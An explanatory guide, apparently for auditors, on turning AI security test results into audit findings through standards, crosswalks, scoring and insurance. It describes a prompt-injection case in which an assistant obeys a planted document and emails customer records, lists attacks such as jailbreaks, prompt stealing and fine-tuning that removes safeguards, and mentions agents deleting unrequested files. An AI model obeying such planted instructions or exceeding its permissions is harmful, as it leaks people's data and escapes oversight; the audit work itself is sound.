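A company could keep its certificate after a successful attack if it had assessed the risk, tested the assistant and responded properly. It could also fail to conform without any known leaks if it never carried out its planned tests. Certification auditors call a failure *major* if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results. A dozen unanswered reports of leaks might be evidence of that, but a single leak is unlikely to be.

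The certificate is therefore weak evidence that a particular assistant resists attack. A customer who wants stronger evidence should also ask for the test results and check that the certificate covers the part of the company that runs the assistant.

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, also from 2023, is voluntary guidance organised into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. One of its outcomes, Measure 2.7, is that the organisation evaluates and documents the system's security and resilience. The framework's 2024 generative AI profile, AI 600-1, describes 12 risks that generative AI creates or worsens, and suggests actions such as testing for prompt injection.

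An auditor can use the framework as criteria if the company's policy or a contract adopts it. The tester's report would then be evidence that the company met at least part of Measure 2.7, since somebody evaluated the assistant's security and documented the result. The leaks wouldn't violate Measure 2.7, but ignoring them would be a problem under the Manage function, which covers how an organisation responds to its risks.

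The NIST framework doesn't specify an acceptable leak rate. Huang and colleagues make a related criticism, that it sets expectations without providing a way to turn engineering records into reproducible security results. "We follow the NIST framework" is therefore a poor audit criterion. An auditor can check a more specific one, such as "We test every agent against planted instructions before launch, and a named manager must accept any leak rate above 1%."

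The AI Controls Matrix (AICM) comes from the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association. It extends the CSA's older list of controls for cloud services, and the first version, from July 2025, has 243 control objectives in 18 domains. It is closer to an engineer's work than ISO/IEC 42001, with objectives such as access rights, logging and model security. It also separates the responsibilities of cloud providers, model providers, application providers and customers. This helps if the company bought its assistant, because the vendor may be responsible for building the approval step and the company for switching it on.

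Companies can publish their answers to a questionnaire that goes with the matrix. These answers are management's own statements, so an auditor should ask for the settings, logs and test results behind them. If a company answered that it limits its agents' access to tools, but the test showed that the assistant could email anyone, the result contradicts the answer. If the limits worked but an attacker misused a permitted recipient, the same leak would not prove the answer false.

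### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 has more legal force than the voluntary standards, but it applies only to AI that the Act classifies as high-risk. An assistant that summarises ordinary business documents probably isn't high-risk, while a system that screens job applicants, such as the recruitment model, generally is.

According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must also be resilient against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change how the systems are used, what they produce or how well they perform. Where appropriate, the technical solutions must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

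- *data poisoning*
- *model poisoning*, or tampering with ready-made components used in training
- *adversarial examples* or *model evasion*, meaning inputs designed to cause the model to make a mistake
- *confidentiality attacks*
- *model flaws*

Prompt injection isn't on this list. A planted instruction arguably fits the wording on adversarial examples, and the leak it causes could make it a confidentiality attack. If the assistant were high-risk, the general duty of resilience would cover the attack either way.

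If a high-risk assistant misread an employee's request and emailed the wrong company, there would be no attack, so the auditor would turn to a different paragraph of Article 15, which requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The article mentions bias only where a system keeps learning after its release and its biased outputs could influence later inputs. For the recruitment model's bias, the better criterion is usually Article 10, which covers training and testing data.

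The dates changed in July 2026. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the high-risk duties apply as follows:

| Type of system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III), such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products (Annex I), such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

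The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. In December 2026 an auditor can therefore use Article 15 to assess how ready a company is, but can't report a breach of it.

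Once the duties apply, the main evidence will be the provider's technical documentation, which must show that the system complies. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* suggests checking for documented accuracy, error rates and limits, and for reports of robustness tests under difficult conditions. Under the Digital Omnibus, a system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, but not its accuracy requirements.

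It is uncertain whether one successful attack breaches Article 15. The technical solutions need only be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and the law firm Lewis Silkin sees an element of proportionality in this. The proportionate reading is more convincing than a strict one, since no provider can promise that every attack on a language model will fail. But the duty to be resilient has no stated exception, so a strict reader could argue that a system which leaked in 12 of 40 trials was not resilient. Even under the proportionate reading, a provider with no relevant safeguard is in a weak position.

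Another part of the Digital Omnibus supports this reading, though only by analogy. The ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent covers some systems not built for that purpose. Providers of such systems need reasonable and adequate safeguards. According to the regulation's introduction, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely, and providers should respond when people get around the safeguards. Lawmakers did not treat every circumvention as proof of a breach. When applying Article 15, an authority could likewise sensibly ask what safeguards the provider had, how well they worked, and what the provider did after learning of the attack.

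Nolte et al. find shortcomings in the Act's provisions in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, and hope to inform the standards and measurement methods that will support them. The relevant security standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2026) from the European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC, is still a draft. It has separate measures for each attack that Article 15 names and a further part on threats to generative models. It also covers acceptance criteria for tests and assumptions about what the attacker knows. Both would help with the assistant, whose 30% leak rate means little to an auditor without a limit to compare it with.

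The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* lists a publication date of 12 January 2027 and marks the draft as not harmonised. A *harmonised* standard is officially recognised by the EU, so following it creates a presumption of compliance with the law. Until the EU recognises this one, a provider can use the draft to plan its tests but can't rely on it as legal proof of compliance.

### Certifying an agent with AIUC-1

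AIUC-1 is a private certification scheme for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also works on insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. Its requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society.

The scheme's criteria suit the assistant better than those of a general management standard because they address what an agent can do, including leaking data and using tools unsafely. An outside auditor reviews policies and technical safeguards, and the scheme also requires regular testing of the agent. For the assistant, the evidence would include its tool permissions, the records of its approval step, and the results of attacks with planted documents.

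An agent need not fail because one attack in thousands succeeded, particularly if another control stops the damage. If the assistant obeyed a planted instruction but an employee blocked the email, the test would show a weakness in the model and a working control. If the email went out because nobody had to approve it, the same test would show a missing control. A pass mark based only on whether the assistant obeyed the instruction would treat these two results alike.

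A buyer should therefore ask for the test report as well as the certificate, and check which version of the agent the auditor tested, which tools it had and what counted as a failure. A certificate from before the company connected the assistant to email would provide almost no information about this leak. The scheme's requirements change over time, so the buyer should also check which edition the auditor used. The start-up's insurance work gives it a reason to want strict tests, because failures lead to claims, but it also gains when more companies get certified.

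## Translating codes into controls with a crosswalk

None of the assistant's codes names a control that the company should have had. A crosswalk, which links the entries of one list to those of another, can help the auditor find suitable controls. It can also mislead, because the linked entries range from those that cover the same thing to those that somebody merely thought were related.

### Making a crosswalk

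The OSCAL Foundation (2025), which works on a machine-readable format for security controls, gives a typical reason for making a crosswalk. An organisation that already complies with part of NIST 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls, wants to know how far it also complies with PCI DSS, the security standard for payment cards. A crosswalk saves it from comparing the two documents line by line.

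To make one, people usually:

1. choose two documents and write down the version of each
2. decide what counts as a link
3. compare the entries and record each link with a reason
4. ask somebody else to repeat a sample without seeing the first answers
5. publish the table and correct it when either document changes

The second step largely determines what the table is good for. NIST IR 8477, a 2024 guide to mapping documents onto each other, includes a method with five relations from set theory. Each entry counts as the set of everything it covers:

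| Relation of A to B | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | A and B cover the same things | Excessive Agency in OWASP's 2025 and 2026 lists, if its scope stayed the same |
| Subset | B covers everything in A, and more | CWE-1427 (prompt injection) and its parent CWE-77 (command injection) |
| Superset | A covers everything in B, and more | CWE-77 and CWE-1427 |
| Intersecting | They share something, but each also covers something else | CWE-862 (missing permission check) and LLM02:2026 (disclosure) |
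| None | They share nothing | CWE-22 (path traversal) and E0301 (toxic output) |

The right relation for CWE-862 (a missing permission check) and LLM02 (a data leak) is "intersecting". A missing permission check can leak data, but it can also let someone delete data, and data can leak for other reasons.

Comparing a risk with a control is harder, because a risk is something that can go wrong and a control is something people do. One solution is to treat a control as the set of failures it would prevent or detect. Most links are then intersections. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) OWASP Top 10* (2026) uses the NIST method to link OWASP's list of web risks to a catalogue of controls. In this mapping, Broken Access Control intersects with a configuration control and with continuous monitoring. Both links are rated 3, apparently on the method's ten-point scale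 for the strength of a relation. The low rating seems fair, since a company could monitor its systems perfectly and still give people access they shouldn't have.

The mapping takes 52 pages to cover ten risks because one risk can have many controls. A good crosswalk also records where there is no link, since an empty cell could mean either that no control applies or that nobody has looked. In a similar mapping of NIST AI 600-1, Secure Controls Framework found no applicable control for a suggested action that lists factors such as offensive output and psychological harm.

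### OWASP's two crosswalks

OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications has an appendix that links its ten risks to fixed versions of nine other frameworks and taxonomies. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* names eight of them:

| What the auditor or tester wants to know | Linked documents |
|---|---|
| Which related OWASP risk is it? | Top 10 for Agentic Applications, GenAI Data Security 2026 |
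| How does the attack work? | MITRE ATLAS, MITRE ATT&CK |
| What is the underlying mistake? | CWE |
| What should the organisation do? | NIST AI RMF, NIST AI 600-1, CSA AI Controls Matrix |

Only the documents in the last row are likely to lead to audit criteria. The links to ATLAS and CWE help a tester who has an OWASP code find the corresponding entries, but they can't replace the facts of the finding. For example, LLM01 may map to both direct and indirect prompt injection in ATLAS, and only the test record shows which one happened.

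It is safer to take the codes from OWASP than from news coverage. Cyber Security News correctly reports that Improper Output Handling fell to tenth place, but its table gives that risk the code LLM06. A reader who copied the code would look up the controls for Unbounded Consumption instead.

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), published on 1 September, is much larger. It links 51 entries from four lists to 25 frameworks, including the EU AI Act and standards from NIST and ISO. Volunteers maintain the resulting 1,275 pairs, and a single pair can contain several links.

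| Date of the copy | Entries | Frameworks | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 41 | 20 | 820 |
| June 2026 | 41 | 21 | 861 |
| September 2026 | 51 | 25 | 1,275 |

The April figures come from *GenAI Security Crosswalk* by Guilherme Junior, who leads the work, and the June figures come from OWASP's *GenAI Data Security Initiative*. The 41 entries were the ten language-model risks, the ten agentic risks and 21 data-security risks.

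The number of frameworks changed by only one between April and June, but the two lists have just 12 frameworks in common. The April list includes the EU AI Act and FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services. The June list has neither, but adds others such as COBIT, a framework for managing information technology. The two descriptions may cover different parts of the project. A company that needs a particular framework should check for it by name rather than rely on the total.

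OWASP also publishes a crosswalk between its agentic list and AIUC-1, the certification scheme for agents. OWASP describes it as bidirectional, so a tester can start from a risk and an auditor can start from a requirement. However, a link doesn't support the same conclusion in both directions. For example, if every failure that a requirement addresses is a kind of Excessive Agency, an agent that fails the requirement has an Excessive Agency problem, but an agent that meets it may still have other kinds of Excessive Agency.

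### Exporting and scoring the links

The crosswalk has 1,275 pairs, so many companies will want software to read it. OSCAL (Open Security Controls Assessment Language) is a NIST format that programs use to exchange information about controls. According to Guilherme Junior, the April version could export its results as an OSCAL 1.1.2 *component definition*, which companies can import into compliance software such as ServiceNow or Archer.

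This saves typing, but the format is risky because a component definition normally describes how a product or process implements controls, and a crosswalk doesn't show what a particular company has implemented. Whoever imports the file should mark every control as "not assessed" until somebody has checked it. The OSCAL Foundation has described a separate OSCAL model for mappings, which suits a crosswalk better because it is meant to record links between frameworks.

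The crosswalk's web application also scores coverage. A user selects the frameworks that the company implements, and the application shows the gaps. The April version had three levels of evidence:

| Level | What the user has to provide |
|---|---|
| Self-assessed | Ticked boxes |
| Partially validated | Some output from testing tools |
| Tool-validated | Evidence for at least 20 entries, from testing tools or a compliance report |

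The levels are a good idea because they show whether anyone has tested anything. But the top level required evidence for only 20 of the 41 entries, so a company could reach it with no evidence for the other 21. Accepting compliance reports as evidence is also questionable. The project's own software generates such reports from the crosswalk, so counting one would mean using the crosswalk to validate itself.

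Tool output also needs checking. LAAF, one of the accepted tools, sets a 5% threshold for its injection stage, apparently the highest attack success rate allowed. The assistant's 30% is far above that. After a repair, the tester would need at least 73 trials without a leak to bring the upper end of the 95% Wilson interval below 5%. LAAF sets a 0% threshold for some other stages, and no finite number of trials can prove that the rate is zero.

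### Why links do not chain

A company may have one crosswalk from CWE to the OWASP list and another from the OWASP list to its own controls. Joining the two to map CWE to the controls often produces false links.

Let A = {1, 2}, B = {2, 3} and C = {3, 4}. A and B share 2, and B and C share 3, but A and C share nothing.

Two entries can each overlap with a third without being related to each other. CWE-502, deserialization of untrusted data, overlaps with LLM04:2026 Supply Chain because loading somebody else's model file can run hostile code. LLM04 also overlaps with a control that requires the company to check where its training data came from. But checking training data doesn't protect against a hostile model file, so CWE-502 and the control have no useful connection.

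Some chains are safe:

- If A is a subset of B, and B is a subset of C, then A is a subset of C.
- If A intersects B, and B is a subset of C, then A and C share at least something.
- If A equals B, A has the same relation to C as B does.

If A is a subset of B and B only intersects C, nothing follows about A and C. Readers can't chain mappings in a crosswalk that records only "linked", because they don't know which relation applies.

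Indirect paths can still serve as a check. Cloud Security Alliance's *Validating LLM Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* recommends comparing the links a language model proposes with links from an independent method, and suggests investigating any differences. One such method is to go from the AI Controls Matrix to the target through the CIS Controls, a general list of security safeguards. This is sensible as long as nobody assumes the indirect path is right, since a difference may just come from a faulty link in that path.

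The article also warns that analysts who all agree with the model may be showing groupthink. It proposes testing the model with *minimal pairs*, a linguistics term for two items that differ in one small respect. For the assistant, a pair might be "The company records every email the agent sends" and "The company approves every email the agent sends". The sentences differ only in the verb, but only the approval could have stopped the leak.

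### From the assistant's codes to an audit finding

The tester coded the assistant's failure as LLM01 and LLM03 in the 2026 language-model list, and as ASI01 and ASI02 in the agentic list. In OWASP's data-security list, DSGAI01 (Sensitive Data Leakage) fits the leak, and DSGAI06 (Tool, Plugin & Agent Data Exchange Risks) fits the misuse of the email tool.

An auditor who looked up four of these codes in 25 frameworks and found three controls per code in each one would have 300 results. The auditor can discard most of them by keeping only those from frameworks the company has adopted or must follow.

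Guilherme Junior highlights several links for the agentic list, which also show why the auditor has to read the linked text:

| Linked entry | What it covers | Use for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Human oversight of high-risk systems | An approval step is a form of oversight, but the assistant probably isn't high-risk |
| ISO/IEC 42001, A.5.2 | A process for assessing an AI system's impact | Relevant if the company has adopted the standard, though an assessment can't stop an email |
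| ISO/IEC 27001, A.8.2 | Accounts with special access rights | Relevant only if the assistant has such an account |
| NIST AI RMF, Govern 1.7 | Retiring AI systems safely | Little or none |

ISO/IEC 27001 is the general standard for managing information security. The weakest link is the one to Govern 1.7, which the crosswalk uses as the basis for a policy on how independently an agent may act. A company does need a way to switch off an agent, but a plan for retiring the assistant would not have required anyone to check its email.

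None of the four entries requires an employee to approve the assistant's messages. The link to Article 14 is at least a reason to look for a rule about human oversight. Cyber Security News reports that OWASP recommends human approval for sensitive, irreversible actions.

Suppose the auditor then finds such a rule in the company's own policy on AI agents. Suppose also that the tester used invented customers and an outside address under the tester's control. The finished finding could look like this:

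| Element | Text of the finding |
|---|---|
| Title | The AI assistant can email customer records to outsiders without approval (LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency) |
| Criteria | Clause 4 of the company's AI agent policy requires an employee to approve any message with customer data before an agent sends it outside the company. |
| Condition | The assistant has no approval step. In 12 of 40 trials (30%, 95% interval 18% to 45%), it followed an instruction in a document (AML.T0051.001) and emailed invented customer records to an outside address (AML.T0086). The auditor confirmed the email settings and watched 10 more trials, 3 of which ended in a leak. |
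| Cause | The email tool does not check whether the assistant may send a message (CWE-862). The launch checklist omits clause 4, so nobody noticed the missing step. The assistant also confuses documents with instructions (CWE-1427). |
| Effect | The test exposed no real customers. In daily use, an outsider could obtain customer records (P0300, S0301), which would breach a client's contract. CVSS 3.1 rates a successful attack 7.5, or High. |

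A note below the finding should give the versions: CWE 5.0, ATLAS 2026.07 and the 2026 edition of the OWASP list.

The auditor can use this to recommend building the approval step and adding clause 4 to the launch checklist. Without the checklist change, the next agent could have the same problem. That change has no CWE code, so a finding generated from the codes alone would omit it.

The finding would still be valid without its codes, but not without clause 4. If the company had no such policy, the auditor would need other criteria, such as a promise to a customer or an adopted standard. The client's contract wouldn't be enough on its own, because the test disclosed no real records.

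### Keeping the links up to date

A correct link can become wrong when either document changes. The April and June copies of the crosswalk use the 2025 edition of the language-model list. Someone who looks up the assistant's code for Excessive Agency, LLM03, in those copies will find controls for Supply Chain, because Excessive Agency was LLM06 in that edition.

The requirements that the codes map to can change too. The April copy has a checklist for complying with the EU AI Act by August 2026. The EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, so a company still using the checklist could report a breach of duties that don't apply yet.

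The April copy also refers to Article 52 of the Act alongside Articles 14 and 15, which cover human oversight and security. This may be left over from an early draft, in which Article 52 dealt with transparency. In the final Act, Article 50 covers transparency, and Article 52 covers the procedure for general-purpose models with systemic risk. The security policy of the GenAI Security Crosswalk classes a wrong article number as a reportable security fault and sets a 30-day target for fixing or announcing confirmed faults. That is a good rule because a wrong article number can lead a company to build the wrong control.

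MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, so checking all 51 entries after every release would take 612 checks a year for this one framework. A program checks the project's sources for changes every week and opens a task when it finds one. This makes maintainers less likely to miss a change, but someone still has to read the new text and decide whether the link is still correct.

The company can limit its own work by keeping a copy of the few links it uses and recording the version of both documents and the date of the last check. It can then recheck a link when it reopens the finding.

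### When people code the same evidence differently

Two careful people can disagree about a link or score even when both documents are current. Huang and colleagues, whose framework rates attacks based on a system's controls, measured such disagreement on a small scale. Two assessors using the same list of permitted evidence independently scored 15 controls from 0 to 3 in each of two open-source projects, KServe and vLLM.

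The two assessors gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases, or 60%. They agreed on 11 of 15 for vLLM but only 7 of 15 for KServe. Their other scores differed by one level, except for vulnerability scanning in KServe, which one assessor scored 0 and the other 2.

Some agreement would happen by chance, especially as both assessors gave many zeros. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. With p₀ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement expected by chance, it is:

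κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.60 − 0.32) / (1 − 0.32) = 0.41

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Huang and colleagues also give two versions that count near misses as partial agreement. These are 0.58 and 0.73, and they differ in how heavily they penalise larger differences. The results are reasonable for a first attempt, but thirty scores from two people are too few for a precise estimate.

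The assessors disagreed most when a project's documents described a practice but no file proved that anyone enforced it. The same could happen with the assistant if a policy requires approval but the settings don't show an approval step, because one assessor might give credit for the policy and another might give none. Huang and colleagues had the two assessors re-examine the evidence together and kept the lower score if the evidence was still ambiguous.

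This experiment measured scores for controls, so the 60% doesn't carry over to CWE codes or categories of AI incidents. Choosing among 956 weaknesses could be harder than choosing among four scores, or easier, because some weaknesses are so clearly defined. A company can measure its own agreement by having two people code the same 30 findings and comparing their codes before they discuss them. If they often confuse the same two codes, a short written rule will probably help more than further training.

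### Turning links into rules

Huang and colleagues' framework also shows how much can depend on the way someone combines links. For each of the 54 ATLAS techniques it covers, a program looks up the mitigations that ATLAS lists, then the controls that people have linked to each mitigation. Some controls are mandatory, and others are interchangeable.

A mitigation is only as strong as the weakest mandatory control and the best of the alternatives:

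strength = min(lowest mandatory score, highest alternative score)

Suppose a mitigation against leaks by email requires limits on the assistant's permissions, which score 2. It also requires either human approval, which scores 0, or an automatic check of the recipient, which scores 3. The mitigation's strength is min(2, max(0, 3)) = 2.

These strengths determine the attack's feasibility rating. If any *core* mitigation, one that directly blocks the attack, has a strength of 0, the attack gets the highest rating. It gets the lowest rating only if every core mitigation has a strength of 3 and any optional ones have at least 2.

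Huang and colleagues tried two other ways of combining the controls. A strict version makes every control mandatory, while a permissive one lets any control replace the others. If the mitigation in the example is the only one for the attack, the results are:

| Version | Strength of the mitigation | Feasibility of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | min(2, 0, 3) = 0 | 3 (highest) |
| Original | min(2, max(0, 3)) = 2 | 1 |
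| Permissive | max(2, 0, 3) = 3 | 0 (lowest) |

Nothing about the assistant differs between the rows. The ratings differ only because someone made a different decision about which controls can replace which.

The effect was just as marked in the five real projects. For KServe, raising selected controls to the top score reduced the total risk score by 7% in the original version and 10% in the permissive one. In the strict version, every project started with the worst possible total and stayed there, because at least one weak control always prevented the total from improving. A company using the strict version could spend a year improving its security without changing its score.

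Huang and colleagues also checked their rules with a *solver*, a program that searches every permitted combination of scores for a counterexample. The rules passed all 302 checks, which tested whether every input produces a rating, whether each rating stays within the scale, whether the program applies its rules in the right order, and whether a stronger control can ever make an attack look easier. The checks rule out a class of programming errors, but they can't show that a control belongs with a mitigation.

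In a more realistic experiment, Huang and colleagues modified copies of KServe and vLLM by adding an automatically generated list of software components and an automatic security scan of the code. They then scored the copies again from the new files. In each project, exactly one of the 54 techniques moved to the lowest feasibility rating. This small result is believable, since neither addition addresses most attacks on AI. An auditor can also trace the changed rating to a changed file.

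The experiments covered only 15 of the framework's 62 controls, because public code seldom contains evidence of activities such as incident exercises or supplier reviews. The program scores missing evidence as 0, which is cautious for an audit, but a low score can mean either that a company lacks the control or that its evidence is somewhere else.

### Reading "mapped" as "protected"

The most damaging mistake with a crosswalk is to treat a link as proof of protection. If the company says that its framework "covers prompt injection", it could mean any of these:

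| What the company might mean | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The framework has a relevant control | A link in a crosswalk |
| The company has decided to use that control | A policy or statement of applicability |
| The control exists in the assistant | The assistant's settings |
| Employees use it properly | A sample of approval records |
| It stops planted instructions from causing leaks | A test |

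The company in the finished finding could truthfully make the first two claims because it had a policy requiring approval, but the assistant still leaked in 30% of the trials.

A coverage percentage makes the mistake easier. Suppose the company has linked 48 of OWASP's 51 entries to controls. It might report "94% coverage" to its board, whose members could reasonably think that 94% of attacks would fail. The company could avoid that misreading with a longer statement: "We have identified relevant controls for 48 of 51 risks and tested them for 6."

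### Linking threats to regulation and financial loss

Some managers want to look beyond controls to what a failure could cost. In *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, Huwyler (2025) tries to connect technical threats to regulation and money. He reviewed 47 main sources and sorted the threats into nine domains, such as misuse, privacy, bias and drift, which contain 53 more specific threats. He links each domain to one or more of five kinds of loss: confidentiality, integrity, availability, legal and reputation. He also links misuse, poisoning, privacy, bias and drift to NIST AI RMF outcomes, ISO/IEC 42001 controls or both.

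The purpose is to supply inputs for a *Monte Carlo simulation*. A program draws a number of attacks and a cost for each from ranges that experts have estimated, then adds up the costs to get the loss for one simulated year. It repeats this thousands of times. The company can then set aside enough money to cover the loss in, say, 95% of the simulated years.

A simpler calculation shows how this could help with the assistant. If attackers try ten times a year, succeed 30% of the time and cause $50,000 of damage per leak, the expected loss is 10 × 0.30 × $50,000 = $150,000 a year. An approval step that stops nine out of ten leaks would cut that to $15,000, saving $135,000. If attackers try only once a year, the same step would save $13,500. At $40,000 a year, the step would be worth buying in the first case but not the second. The company can take the 30% from its test, but it still has to guess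 the number of attempts.

To test the taxonomy, Huwyler classified 133 incidents that the AI Incident Database had reported between May and November 2025. Every incident fitted a domain. Misuse accounted for 81 (61%), unreliable outputs for 36 (27%) and supply chain for 7 (5%), and the remaining 9 fell in the other six domains. The domains are therefore broad enough to cover these incidents, but the test does not show that two people would put the same incident in the same domain.

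The assistant's leak falls under two domains. Prompt injection belongs to misuse, for which Huwyler expects mainly reputational and legal losses, while leaked personal data belongs to privacy, which has confidentiality and legal losses. An analyst has to choose one domain or count the leak twice, and the choice affects which costs enter the simulation.

The links to standards need checking before anyone relies on them in an audit. Huwyler links poisoning to control 6.3.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 and drift to control 6.4.1, but the standard has no controls with those numbers. The paper links bias to 6.2.2, which covers general requirements for an AI system. For privacy, it uses the AI RMF's Measure 2.7, on security and resilience, although Measure 2.10 deals with privacy directly. The link between bias and Measure 2.11, on fairness, is sound.

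The text is also inconsistent about which failures were most common. The methods section gives unreliable outputs and biases, whereas the results section puts misuse far ahead and describes the count for biases as low. Huwyler plausibly attributes that low count to under-reporting, since companies seldom publish such failures. Linking threats to losses is still useful, but a company should supply its own links and cost estimates.

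### Crossing the lists with insurance

A company may want insurance against leaks it can't prevent. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026, revised June 2026) uses a crosswalk to compare 55 threats, mostly from the OWASP lists, ATLAS and related sources, with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 pairs, using language models to help find sources. They discussed disagreements and chose the more cautious code if they still couldn't agree.

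| Code | Meaning | Pairs | Share of all pairs | Share of pairs with a position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | Public material claims to cover the threat | 243 | 17.0% | 52.7% |
| Silent | The policy neither clearly covers nor excludes it | 127 | 8.9% | 27.5% |
| Excluded | The policy or an added clause rules it out | 91 | 6.4% | 19.7% |
| No position | The product is unrelated, or there is too little evidence | 969 | 67.8% | – |

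The 53% and 17% figures count pairs of threats and products, so it would be misleading to report either as the share of AI threats that insurers cover. One broad product can add dozens of affirmative codes. Leung and colleagues gave 44 to the liability insurance from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, the start-up behind AIUC-1. Many threats also overlap. For instance, direct and indirect prompt injection are separate rows, although they nearly always raise the same question about cover.

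An affirmative code usually rests on marketing. If an insurer's product page mentions hallucination, the pair counts as affirmative even if the contract contains conditions that would defeat most claims. Leung and colleagues call their count an upper limit and expect that a study of actual contracts would find substantially less cover. An affirmative code therefore doesn't mean that the insurer will pay, just as "mapped" doesn't mean "protected" in a crosswalk.

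The assistant has what the programmer Simon Willison calls the *lethal trifecta*: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to communicate with outsiders. Leung and colleagues found no insurance product that clearly covers or excludes this combination, and they coded both AI insurance and ordinary cyber insurance as silent on it. An insurer might cover a resulting leak as a cyber incident or an agent failure, or refuse the claim under an AI exclusion.

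They recommend removing one of the three features before looking for insurance. For the assistant, the obvious one to remove is outside email, if its work allows. An approval step is a weaker substitute, because an employee can still approve the wrong message. The company should also ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers data that an agent sends out after reading a planted instruction. Describing the event in that letter will be more useful than citing "LLM01", because the insurer has to decide whether the contract covers what happened.

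The number of products advertised as covering a threat is a poor guide to how often that threat causes trouble. Leung and colleagues describe a companion study, "Coverage Without Casualties?", which matched the 55 threats to 3,054 public incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products were advertised as covering model drift, for which the study found no incidents, but only three as covering deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift may still be expensive, since a company can lose money on a slowly worsening model without anyone reporting an incident.

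## Checking what the lists leave out

A crosswalk can only link failures that already have entries. The recruitment model's bias has no code in CWE, ATLAS or the NIST taxonomy, so a company that files its findings by those codes will probably lose that finding or put it under an unsuitable heading. The company can learn how often this happens by trying to code each of its existing findings in every list.

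### Measuring coverage

1. Choose the findings before opening the lists, preferably from the company's own tests and incident records.
2. Write down the version of each list.
3. Have two people separately look for each finding in every list.
4. Label each result as clear, vague, conflicting or none.
5. Count the labels for each list and note the cause of every gap.

An entry is *clear* if it covers the finding and is specific enough to help someone fix, reproduce or count it. An entry is *vague* if it covers the finding only in very broad terms, or if the list's owner discourages its use. The result is *conflicting* if two entries seem to fit but imply different things, or if the two people still disagree after rereading the definitions. The result is *none* if no entry fits without stretching its definition.

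The eight findings in this example are invented, and the OWASP column combines both of its lists:

| Finding | CWE | ATLAS | OWASP | AVID effect view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant obeys a planted document and emails customer records | Clear | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| AI tool lets an attacker read files outside its folder | Clear | Vague | None | Clear |
| Jailbreak produces an insulting poem | Conflicting | Clear | Clear | Clear |
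| Recruitment model scores women lower | None | None | None | Clear |
| Chatbot invents a refund policy and an employee applies it | Vague | None | Clear | Clear |
| Two agents keep approving each other's orders until the budget runs out | Vague | None | Clear | None |
| Altered road sign fools a car's camera | Clear | Clear | None | Clear |
| Agent deletes files that nobody asked it to delete | Vague | None | Clear | Vague |
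| **Clear entries** | **3 of 8** | **3 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **6 of 8** |

Every finding has a clear entry in at least one list, so this company can fill the gaps in ATLAS with codes from OWASP or AVID. AVID does best partly because its codes describe results, which a tester can usually see, but those codes wouldn't help an engineer find the cause.

The four findings with no entry in ATLAS all happened without an attacker. If the company had tested only for attacks, it would have had four findings instead of eight, and ATLAS would have had a clear entry for three of the four. The percentage with a clear entry therefore depends heavily on who chose the findings. Eight findings are also far too few for a reliable percentage, since the 95% Wilson interval for 3 of 8 runs from 14% to 69%.

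Some entries match an incident by name but not by definition. ATLAS technique AML.T0101 describes an attacker destroying data with an agent's tools. Nobody attacked this agent, so the technique doesn't cover the deleted files. An analyst who searched only by keyword would record it as a match and miss the gap in the list.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team examined 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 to see how well existing security frameworks hold up (Davison, 2026, *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats*). A sample like this shows what attackers try but leaves out anyone who avoided detection. It also provides more evidence about people misusing a working model than about models that fail.

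### Attacks missing from ATLAS and NIST

Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, carried out a similar comparison with known attacks instead of findings. They sorted the attacks into eleven types by technical method. One type has six subtypes, which makes 16 attacks to look up. They found five missing from ATLAS and two missing from the 2025 NIST taxonomy:

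| Attack | In plain words | ATLAS | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | Working out an unknown fact about a person in the training data | None | NISTAML.032 |
| Property inference | Working out a general fact about the training data, such as the share of women | None | NISTAML.034 |
| Prompt stealing | Reconstructing a secret prompt from a model's outputs | None | NISTAML.038 |
| Code injection | Hiding a program in a model file | Two codes | None |
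| Adversarial fine-tuning | Giving a model further training that removes its safeguards | None | None |
| Rowhammer | Changing bits in a computer's memory by repeatedly accessing nearby cells | None | NISTAML.031 |

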